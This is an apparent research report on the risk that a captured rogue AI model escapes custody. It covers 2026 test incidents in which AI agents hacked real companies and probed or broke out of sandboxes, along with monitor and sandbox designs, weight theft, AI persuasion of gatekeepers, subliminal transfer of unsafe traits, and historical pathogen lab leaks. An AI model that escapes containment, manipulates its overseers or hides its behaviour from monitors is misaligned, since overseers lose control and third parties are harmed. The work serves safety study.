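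Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. When separate copies of the model looked at each command's output in isolation, they judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only 1 percent of its actions. Adding further signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say that it might be, but didn't clearly change what it did. In reruns that explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

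The reruns also cast doubt on the most encouraging part of the July account. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped when it realised its target was real. When the model was restarted from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. In the original run, it may have had many chances to stop and eventually taken one.

Anthropic tested newer models in fully simulated versions of similar exercises. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were fake, which was true in these tests. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

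### Other tests that reached the internet

Google's Gemini also broke into three companies' systems during tests by Irregular. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that the fictional target again shared its name with a real business. In one run the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in two others it found login details in public code repositories. Google says Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. Google judged that the intrusions had done no damage, so it didn't disclose them until The Wall Street Journal asked about them in September.

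Meta had a similar problem with its Muse Spark 1.1 model. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed another company's internal systems. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, so no barrier failed in its case. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents needed to download tools, and the institute had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The agents never tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems.

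| Case | What let the agent out | When it happened | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Unintended internet access in Irregular's environment | From April | Anthropic found them in old transcripts on July 24 |
| Anthropic's early Opus 4.6 | The same | January | Anthropic came across omitted transcripts in August |
| Google's Gemini | The same | May | Irregular told Google in late July |
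| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | The same | By late July | Irregular told the affected labs in late July |
| AISI's tests | Internet access that AISI had allowed | July 25 to 28 | A security alert on July 28 |

AISI found its problem in three days. Most of the other discoveries took months, and Anthropic's came from a search prompted by someone else's accident. The two victims Anthropic could initially reach had noticed nothing. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, but the removal didn't alert Anthropic to the attack.

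Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. Raftari (2026) concludes in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that a review that finds no problems means little unless the organisation can show that its records are complete and that its search would have found any.

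Two further cases came closer to an attack on the sandbox itself. In April, Anthropic described a test in which it had told Mythos to escape. According to Gold's *What went wrong*, the model got out and then emailed an Anthropic researcher, which it wasn't supposed to be able to do. The email made the escape obvious, but Gold doesn't say which barrier failed.

*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, November 2026) reports that when the proxy that relayed its sandbox's network traffic failed, an internal OpenAI model built its own network messages and probed Amazon's cloud services for a route to the internet. This is evidence of how readily an agent will attack its isolation, but the attempt doesn't show that the isolation failed.

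### Which barriers failed most often

Misconfiguration accounts for most of the cases. Anthropic's four incidents, Google's three intrusions and Meta's one all depended on unintended internet access. The AISI case was a deliberate choice and belongs in a separate category.

There were fewer separate failures than the number of victims suggests. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that Google's incident involved the same issue that had affected other labs (*Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain. That seems fair for the open connections, but it doesn't explain why some models kept attacking after recognising that a target was real.

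A flaw in a trusted supporting service caused the Hugging Face attack, the most severe known case. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguishes that attack from the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic.

Agents have also defeated the isolation itself, though less often. OpenAI's long-horizon model got past the block on outside access. Raftari notes that on July 9, during the Hugging Face episode, agents took full control of the virtual machine that contained a testing sandbox. This is a more direct precedent for a breakout than anything documented in the history of malware analysis.

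The count is weak evidence of how strong a properly closed sandbox would be, since an agent with an open connection has no reason to break anything. Anthropic's review of its recent internal evaluations is more informative. It found that models had used various misconfigurations, but it found no case of a model breaking through Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach outside resources. That is encouraging, although the review covers only what automated monitors could find in the transcripts.

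### What applies to a captured model

All these cases came from evaluations, not studies of captured models. Investigators studying a captured model could easily repeat the practical mistakes, because they would use much the same virtual machines, harnesses and outside contractors. Irregular, which specialises in this work, had an open connection for months without knowing, and a police laboratory would have less practice.

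Investigators studying a captured model are less likely to give it the kind of instructions these models had. Evaluators had told the models to attack something, often with no limits on where to look, and had switched off safeguards that come with the public versions. Investigators can choose tasks that involve no hacking, or give the model no tools. They would also know they were handling something dangerous, so they would have more reason to watch each run as it happened.

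A captured model could be worse in other ways. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had coordinated with others, hidden evidence or pursued a goal beyond its exercise. IM1's agents, however, coordinated on a large scale, and some experimented with faking their own records. A model that had already survived outside its lab would presumably be even better at finding a way out.

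The figures also can't be used to estimate the chance of escape per run. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, but many of the other runs may have had no open connection. A captured model is also not chosen at random, since people would be studying it because it had misbehaved.

### Better sandboxes and disconnected sites

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes the company had made by the end of August. Hacking tests now have no internet access by default, and someone must verify this before each evaluation begins. A classifier checks the model's actions as it works. If the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its earlier incidents, but it built them after those incidents,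 so a new kind of escape would be a harder test.

Anthropic also recommends letting the model attack the sandbox before the real tests begin. The model first checks the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. For a captured model, this test is useful mainly if the attack succeeds, because a failed attempt might mean either that the sandbox is secure or that the model found a weakness and did not reveal it.

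*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, is meant to work even after an agent has taken over the machine it runs on. It puts the agent and its tools in one virtual machine and the supervising software in another. Features of the processor keep the two apart and protect both from the host computer. The agent's machine has no usable network connection or disk of its own, so its file and network requests must go through the supervising machine. That machine checks each request against a list of what the agent may use, supplies any passwords needed and keeps a log.

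Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent controls everything in its own machine and that the host may be helping it. The agent still can't change the rules, read the passwords or alter the log if the processor, its built-in software and the supervising machine remain secure. This would address the problem METR had with IM1, whose agents had tampered with the software that carried out their commands. The log would show what the agent had asked to read, write or contact, but not everything it computed.

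Airlock would not by itself have prevented the most common mistake of 2026, because it enforces whatever rules its user sets, even if they give the agent general internet access. Its guarantees don't cover the misuse of permitted outside services, such as the package service through which OpenAI's agents got out. They also exclude physical attacks and some covert channels, such as signals hidden in the timing of requests. Airlock protects the machine where the agent's tools run, so a captured model's weights would need separate protection if they were on another server.

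The prototype runs on a small development board with an Arm processor, and versions for AMD and Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation. File operations and short network messages slowed by less than 15 percent, and network bandwidth fell by half or more. That loss would hardly matter to people studying a captured model, who might want a slow connection anyway. But speed measurements don't show whether a capable agent could find a flaw in the supervising software.

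A simpler answer is to remove the network. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that labs might have to fly engineers to a data centre and have them plug in there, rather than run risky tests through the cloud. Every intrusion described here went over a network, so a test site with an air gap (no network connection to the outside world) would have prevented them all. This is inferred from how the attacks worked, since none of the tests took place at such a site. An air gap would also slow the work, because staff would have to bring in every tool and software package beforehand.

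Ji also wants companies to be able to cut off a model's network access by hand. AISI's quick shutdown suggests this can work once somebody notices a problem. A manual cutoff would have helped little in the tests at Irregular, because for months nobody knew there was a connection.

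## How could the model get out without breaking the sandbox?

Somebody could carry a captured model's weights out of a laboratory even if its sandbox works perfectly. The evidence is strongest for leaks and thefts, since several companies have already lost control of model weights this way. It is next strongest for employees releasing the model on their own, followed by the model persuading people to let it out, and then by published findings that help outsiders rebuild it. Many careful experiments have also shown that a model's outputs can pass some of its traits to another model, but they give the least reason to expect the whole system to return.

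### Leaks and thefts

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. People outside Meta already had the files, so nobody had to break into the company to get them.

The French company Mistral lost a model in much the same way. In January 2024 an anonymous user put a model called miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Mistral had watermarked the copy, but a watermark can at best help trace a leak and doesn't stop anyone from downloading the file.

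In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and anime images, and stole the weights of its image generator. The weights were soon on file-sharing networks.

None of these models was rogue. The cases became known only because someone published the files. A government that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, so the number of thefts could be higher.

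Meta and Mistral both lost control of their weights after giving copies to people they trusted. Anyone who shares a captured model takes the same risk, because each institution that receives it adds staff, machines and backups to secure. As an illustration, if each institution independently had a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of its copy, one institution would have a 1 − 0.98⁵ chance of a loss over five years, or about 10 percent. With ten institutions, the chance of at least one loss over the same period would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

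RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of who might steal weights. It identifies 38 distinct attack methods and sorts attackers into five classes.

| Class | Who the attackers are | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
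| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on routine operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

They also set out five security levels, each meant to stop the corresponding class of attacker. They wrote for AI developers, but a police evidence store or a university group would probably struggle to stop the third class, let alone an intelligence service that wanted IM1 for its hacking skills.

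Experts can make basic mistakes too. The company behind the misconfigured tests of 2026 was Irregular, whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

Once a model's weights are out, its developer can no longer see who is using it or cut off their access. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says the safeguards on a model that people run themselves are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. A thief could also train a captured model further, so the re-released system might be worse than the one investigators captured.

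### Staff who run a copy elsewhere

An employee with permission to use a captured model could break custody by copying it to a less restricted computer. The employee might mean no harm.

Impatience could lead an analyst to take the model out of the sandbox. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its servers, safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked some of the work because they misclassified it as hacking, according to CBS News. The company sensibly switched to open-weight models, but an analyst facing a similar obstacle while studying a captured model might be tempted to move it to an unmonitored machine for an afternoon.

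Others want money or a better job. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing systems to a personal account over about a year, while working on ventures in China. A US jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Documents like these are easier to smuggle out than a large model's weights, but Ding's job gave access to them, and Google didn't notice in time.

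Sympathy for the model has also led an employee to break the rules. In 2022 Google had Blake Lemoine, an engineer, test its LaMDA chatbot for discriminatory language. After long conversations with LaMDA, Lemoine decided that it was sentient, tried to find it a lawyer and published a transcript. Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Lemoine didn't release any weights, and there is no sign that LaMDA was trying to get out. Still, talking to the model changed what he was willing to do, even though he was an engineer assigned to test it.

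There is less evidence that ideology motivates leaks. Someone who believes all AI should be free might see releasing a captured model as a public service, but there doesn't seem to be a documented case of an employee leaking weights for that reason.

### Could the model talk its way out?

People worried that an AI might persuade someone to let it out long before models could hold a conversation. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began playing a game in which one person plays an AI confined to a computer and another plays its gatekeeper. They chat by text for at least two hours, and the AI's player wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily agrees to let it out. Yudkowsky won both games that year, with $10 and $20 at stake. His essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (Read the Sequences) describes three more games, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He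 won the first, lost the other two, and then stopped.

The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers. Later results are mixed. Tuxedage argues in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that winning as the AI is far easier than most people assume. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

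Yudkowsky's suggested rules put the gatekeeper in a weaker position than a real analyst. Gatekeepers had to keep talking and couldn't consult anyone. If they asked for a week to think, the game skipped ahead a week. A commenter on the lost game pointed out that a sensible person would sleep on a real request and ask other smart people. But tricks didn't count as wins, and a real model could use them. Yudkowsky reasonably calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

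Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) have since measured persuasion by real AI systems in *LLM Wardens*. They asked 120 members of the public to make four decisions each while talking to an AI. In two of these, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal. Participants made the choice that served this goal 65.4 percent of the time. When a second, weaker AI read the conversation and privately warned them about manipulation, the rate fell to 30.4 percent. The first figure includes anyone who would have made the same choice anyway, so persuasion may account for only part of it. Telling the AI about a participant's personality and knowledge didn't make it significantly more successful.

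One of the decisions resembled one an analyst might face. A coding assistant tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder, which was more access than it needed. Warnings reduced its success rate by 39 percentage points, but they also made participants more reluctant to accept advice from honest assistants.

It is less clear whether AI systems persuade better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference across earlier studies. It also found that, with other factors held constant, conversations were more persuasive than single messages, which matters if investigators plan to interview a captured model for weeks. But *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) cites newer research in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts who had an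 incentive to do well.

Levy and colleagues also wrote five scenarios in which an AI manipulates people at a leading AI company. In one, the AI wins over a senior security engineer, who helps smuggle out its weights. They asked eight researchers to rank the scenarios by risk, and almost every scenario came first on one list and last on another. Sceptical researchers mostly doubted that an AI could evade monitoring or coordinate a long campaign across many separate conversations.

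All this is very different from persuading a trained analyst to break custody. Wachowiak's participants chose between job candidates and simulated investment funds. An analyst would have to do something clearly forbidden, probably in several steps and without colleagues noticing, and could lose their career or go to prison. In the one well-documented attempt to persuade a real person outside a study, Mythos 5 pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code but failed. Levy and colleagues add that bad arguments may make a human overseer more suspicious.

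Small requests seem more dangerous. A model could ask for one more software package, a longer run or a brief connection to check a result, and the analyst could agree without thinking of it as a release. The home-folder experiment is reasonably good evidence for this, although its participants had no training in containment.

People can also become attached to a model that isn't trying to persuade them of anything. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, some describing the loss of a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying users within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. The protesters used posts and petitions, and no one is known to have tried to steal the weights. Published transcripts that make a captured model seem sympathetic could lead to a similar campaign, and some of the model's supporters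 might work in the laboratory.

### Traits that pass through a model's outputs

Studying a captured model produces transcripts, code and test results, which may leave the laboratory while the weights stay there. Agents that read these outputs may act on them, as METR found in the Hugging Face attack. Even outputs that look harmless can affect another model that trains on them.

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a model that it loved owls, had this "teacher" continue lists of random numbers, and threw out any answer that contained anything else. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists. That training never mentioned owls, but afterwards the student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from about 12 percent. Code and written reasoning could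 carry traits too. The effect mainly appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling the teacher to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar shift, which makes it favor owls too. Different models represent ideas differently, so numbers from one model don't produce a similar shift in another.

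*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen and, more weakly, in Gemma, but hardly at all in Ministral. In the most extreme result, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student with an ordinary teacher. Some traits moved the wrong way. For example, students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured elephants became less likely to name elephants. A simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so people checking such data by eye would have little chance of spotting the bias.

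*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as fragile. It appeared when the researchers used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, but disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when it had the same instructions as in training, and in 12.9 percent without them.

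Animal preferences are harmless, so experiments with agents are more relevant to a captured model. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher agent to delete things unnecessarily. They collected its plans for safe tasks and discarded any that mentioned deletion or similar actions. Students trained on the rest irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of simulated tasks, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model and 11.2 percent for students of a teacher with a harmless habit. An AI auditor looking for remaining traces of the deletion habit found almost nothing, and removing what it found didn't help. The results varied a lot between training runs.

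Students can also pick up more complicated traits in part. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report that students learned to cheat at computer chess from number lists. They tried to hack the game 58.3 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did this 23.5 percent of the time, although their training data contained neither names nor French.

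The researchers trained those students on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words or numbers, which an ordinary log doesn't include. When the researchers used only the text the teacher had produced, the French habit took 50 times as much data to pass on and was weaker. A record of a captured model's full probabilities can therefore pass on its habits more effectively than a transcript can.

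Because the transfer requires a shared base model, the risk is greatest for people training models from the same base as the captured system. A developer that captured its own model might later train a successor from that base, and old investigation logs could easily end up in the training data. If the captured system ran on published weights such as Qwen's, thousands of other people would be training models from the same base, and any of them might use logs that investigators had posted online. Removing obviously bad passages from the logs wouldn't be enough to prevent the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify traits passed on this way from the changes in a student's weights, which might eventually help developers check for contamination.

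Picking up a trait is still very different from restoring the captured system. In every experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the student fell short of its teacher. One teacher counted letters correctly 95.2 percent of the time, and its best students managed 59.8 percent, up from 27.3 percent before training. A student from a different base model gained nothing. A student also wouldn't automatically get the captured system's harness, notes or stolen passwords. This would be contamination rather than a re-release, but it could still be serious if the student were a very capable new model and the trait were the one that had made its teacher go rogue.

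Someone deliberately copying a model's abilities from its outputs could do better, especially with its written reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in how OpenAI condenses long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning from one model to another, which might make it cheaper to copy a rival's model. Copying would still take a large training project, and the result would be an imitation of the original model.

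Investigators might even use the effect on purpose to expose what a captured model is hiding. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) studied 14 versions of a Llama model, each of which had a secret habit and was trained to deny it. When asked directly, these versions admitted their habits about 22 percent of the time. Student models trained on their everyday chat answers admitted the habits up to 65 percent of the time, apparently because they learned the habit more readily than the denial. However, each student would be another model to keep in custody.

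### Published findings

A report on a captured system could help other people rebuild it, depending on what they already have. If the system ran on published weights, a detailed report might supply the missing harness, prompts and notes. The prompt that reliably sets off the bad behaviour might be only a sentence long. If the weights are secret, readers would have to train a model themselves, so the most useful details would be the training tasks and rewards that produced the behaviour.

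Such knowledge is hard to contain. RAND says the technical insights behind AI models are harder to protect than weights because they are distributed. It lists 44 ways an attacker might get them, but considers the problem manageable and thinks many leading developers may already take the more basic precautions.

Research on emergent misalignment shows that a recipe for making a model behave badly can be short. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as that AI should enslave humans. They published their method and data, and other researchers soon produced the same effect in small open-weight models. This was useful safety research, and the small models posed little danger. Making a model behave badly is much easier than giving it the skill and persistence that IM1 had.

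OpenAI's statement that agents had sometimes earned reward for probing their surroundings is therefore fairly safe to publish, since it explains the fault without showing how to reproduce it. The exact tasks and reward settings would be more useful to an imitator, but also to other developers trying to avoid the same mistake. Spafford faced this difficulty with the Morris worm in 1988. Nobody appears to have rebuilt a rogue AI from a published investigation, but the first detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack came out only in August 2026.

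## Has laboratory work ever brought back a disease that had stopped spreading?

Yes, laboratory work has done this several times, and in 1977 it probably caused a worldwide flu epidemic. In each of the main cases, people were keeping a pathogen (a virus or other organism that causes disease) for research or vaccines after it had stopped spreading outside the laboratory. The holders of a captured model would be in a similar position, and accidents are much better documented in biology than in malware analysis.

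### The flu that returned in 1977

H1N1 influenza disappeared from people in 1957. In May 1977, Chinese scientists isolated an H1N1 virus in north-east China. The Soviet Union reported an outbreak later that year, and the virus then spread around the world. It mainly affected people under about 26, because most older people had caught H1N1 before it disappeared and were still immune. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets (76 percent) fell ill within nine days. The disease was mild, with a death rate slightly below that of an ordinary flu season.

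Flu viruses change constantly as they spread, so if the 1977 virus had been circulating unnoticed since 1957, it should have looked quite different from older strains. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, found that one of its surface proteins was more than 98 percent identical to the same protein in strains collected between 1948 and 1951. The virus might have stayed frozen somewhere in nature, but it was far more likely kept in a laboratory freezer.

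It is less certain how the 1977 virus got out of the freezer. Soviet and Chinese laboratories told the World Health Organization (WHO) that they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time, and WHO ruled out a laboratory accident. Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is the best explanation. Both countries had been testing live flu vaccines, which contain weakened viruses. Many of the 1977 samples could not multiply at higher temperatures, a trait that usually appears only after scientists have weakened a virus for a vaccine. The Chinese virologist C. M. Chu also told Peter Palese, who had helped match the virus to the old strains, that trials had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1.

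Fear of a different flu may have prompted those trials. In early 1976 a swine H1N1 virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It never spread beyond the base, but the United States began a campaign to vaccinate everyone, and other countries started their own research. Burke and Schleunes (2024) argue in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* that scientists thawed old H1N1 strains for this emergency work and accidentally let one out, causing the epidemic that followed.

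The evidence for a trial is incomplete. Chu's account is second-hand and doesn't explain how the virus spread from the recruits to everyone else. Rozo and Gronvall doubt that a single laboratory accident was responsible, because nearly identical viruses turned up in three parts of China almost at once. Their argument is weakened by a genetic estimate, cited in Discover Magazine's *Preparing for a pandemic that never came ended up setting off another*, that the virus was already infecting people in April or May 1976, which would have given it a year to spread from one place.

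Rozo and Gronvall also argue that a failed vaccine trial has little bearing on the risks of laboratory research. Furmanski, in *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards*, replies that the two kinds of work shouldn't be separated. Furmanski's view is more useful for captured models, since both explanations begin with somebody reviving a stored virus to learn from it.

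A close genetic match to an older strain doesn't always prove that an outbreak came from a laboratory. In 1995 Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a 1963 strain that a local laboratory used to make diagnostic tests, and many investigators concluded that it had escaped. But *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost unchanged relatives of the virus caused outbreaks from 2000 onwards, far from any laboratory that worked with it. Those investigators then reconsidered. The case that the 1977 influenza outbreak came from laboratory work is stronger because it doesn't rest on the genetic match alone.

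### Smallpox in Birmingham

The last known natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977. In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with it. She died on September 11. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered, and health officials stopped the outbreak by isolating and vaccinating Parker's contacts.

Parker worked one floor above a laboratory that studied smallpox. *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980), the report of the official inquiry, concluded that she had undoubtedly caught a strain from that laboratory, but could not establish how. The virus might have travelled up an air duct to a room where she made telephone calls, or a visitor might have carried it to her on hands or clothing. Experts later disputed the duct theory in court, magistrates dismissed a safety prosecution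 against the university, and it is still not known how the virus reached her.

Shooter found many weaknesses in the laboratory's precautions. Staff kept smallpox in a freezer with other viruses and didn't disinfect the outside of the containers, so anyone collecting a different virus could have carried smallpox out by accident. One staff member reported having once found the laboratory unlocked and empty.

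Outside inspectors had known about some of the problems. In 1976 a government advisory group let the work continue even though the laboratory had no airlock or shower, partly because its head, Henry Bedson, was experienced and well regarded. WHO inspected the laboratory in May 1978, about two months before Parker caught the virus. After an escape in London in 1973 led to two deaths, experts had recommended offering regular vaccination to people who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory. The medical school adopted the idea but did not pursue it vigorously, and Parker was last vaccinated in 1966.

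### SARS after the epidemic

On July 5, 2003, WHO declared SARS, a severe lung disease, under control after nearly 800 deaths. Within ten months, six people caught it through laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. In Singapore, a student caught it while working with West Nile virus samples that were contaminated with SARS. In Taiwan, a researcher in a hurry cleaned up a leaking waste bag without proper protection, then flew to a conference. Neither infected anyone else.

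Four researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS between February and April 2004. One of them, a graduate student, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus to five more people. The authorities quarantined 747 people before the outbreak ended.

WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) reported that neither of the first two researchers identified was known to have worked with the live virus. According to Jia, the most plausible explanation is that they used a batch of virus that the laboratory believed it had killed but had not tested adequately. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* adds that staff handled this material in a general laboratory, and that WHO could not fully exclude other causes. If the main explanation is right, someone carried the virus out of the secure laboratory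 thinking it was harmless, and the laboratory's physical barriers did not fail.

Developers could make a similar mistake with a captured model if they retrained a copy to remove its dangerous behaviour, saw it pass their tests, and moved it to an ordinary research computer.

### Foot-and-mouth disease from a drain

Britain had been free of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, for nearly six years when it appeared on a Surrey farm in August 2007. The virus descended from a strain that scientists had isolated in 1967 and that no longer circulated anywhere. At nearby Pirbright, a government-funded institute used tiny amounts of the strain, and the vaccine maker Merial grew it in batches totalling thousands of litres.

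The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) concluded that live virus could have entered the site's drains. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the likely route from there was through a damaged pipe that leaked partly treated waste into the ground, and then on construction vehicles that carried contaminated mud past the farms. People at the site had long known about the damaged pipes, but nobody had repaired them.

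Officials then announced that they had eradicated foot-and-mouth disease from the area, but less than a week later it turned up on another farm (CIDRAP News, *UK reports another foot-and-mouth outbreak*, 2007). Their surveillance had missed an infected farm that linked the two groups of cases. Farmers and officials had to kill 1,578 animals, and the outbreak cost about £200 million. In The Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities*, the official reviewer, Iain Anderson, blames a "creeping degradation of standards" and mentions a second accidental leak at Pirbright that November.

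### What the totals leave out

Dhawan and colleagues count 70 accidental leaks from laboratories between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 caused infections in the community and 29 caused deaths. A separate review of the years 2000 to 2021, summarised in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, found 309 incidents, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens. Procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3 percent of the incidents. The 309 incidents include both infections among laboratory workers and escapes, so most may never have affected anyone outside the laboratory.

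Both totals are probably much too low. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* warns that no existing list is complete, partly because the original reports depend on laboratories disclosing their own incidents. Canada has required laboratories to report since 2015, and *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) recorded 40 exposures and two suspected infections in a single year. The worldwide review averages only about 14 incidents a year. Two infections would be a seventh of that, an unlikely share for Canada, although two suspected cases are too few for a firm comparison.

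Some institutions also hide accidents. The first official report on the Beijing outbreak left out two researchers who had been in hospital with SARS in February. After anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the government took 13 years to admit the leak.

Escapes are easiest to recognise when the disease is otherwise gone, so a single case of smallpox in 1978 was bound to prompt an investigation. The escape of a captured model that exists nowhere else should also stand out, if someone can recognise the model's behaviour. But even a complete count of escapes wouldn't give the risk per experiment, because nobody knows how many experiments took place.

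### Fewer places to escape from

In the mid-1970s, 19 establishments in Britain held smallpox virus. WHO was already asking countries to cut the number of laboratories before Parker's death, and the pressure increased afterwards. By 1984 only two laboratories officially kept the virus, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Today the virus is held at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia. WHO inspects both, and an international committee reviews their proposed research. WHO's member states have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy the remaining stocks, because some scientists still want live virus for developing drugs and vaccines.

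The official count was wrong. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room on a US government research campus in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and tests showed that at least two still contained live virus. OpenAI's stray checkpoint was also a surprise, but it was found after ten days rather than decades.

Governments went further with rinderpest, a cattle disease that they declared eradicated in 2011. International agencies asked laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to a few approved sites. Pirbright, which had one of the largest collections, recorded the genetic sequences of its samples and then destroyed more than 3,000 vials, the last of them in 2019. Scientists can still study the sequences without keeping anything infectious.

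A sequence isn't completely safe either, because someone can use it to rebuild the virus. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA they had ordered by mail. To reduce this risk, WHO restricts smallpox DNA as well as the virus, and no laboratory outside the two repositories may hold more than a fifth of the genome.

### Does the comparison work for AI?

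After the Hugging Face attack, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that AI test sites need the same treatment as biocontainment laboratories, according to Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026). In the same article, Dan Lahav of Irregular called containment "a very hard research challenge". Gold said that experiments on dangerous viruses are subject to strict rules, while there are none for stopping AI agents from escaping.

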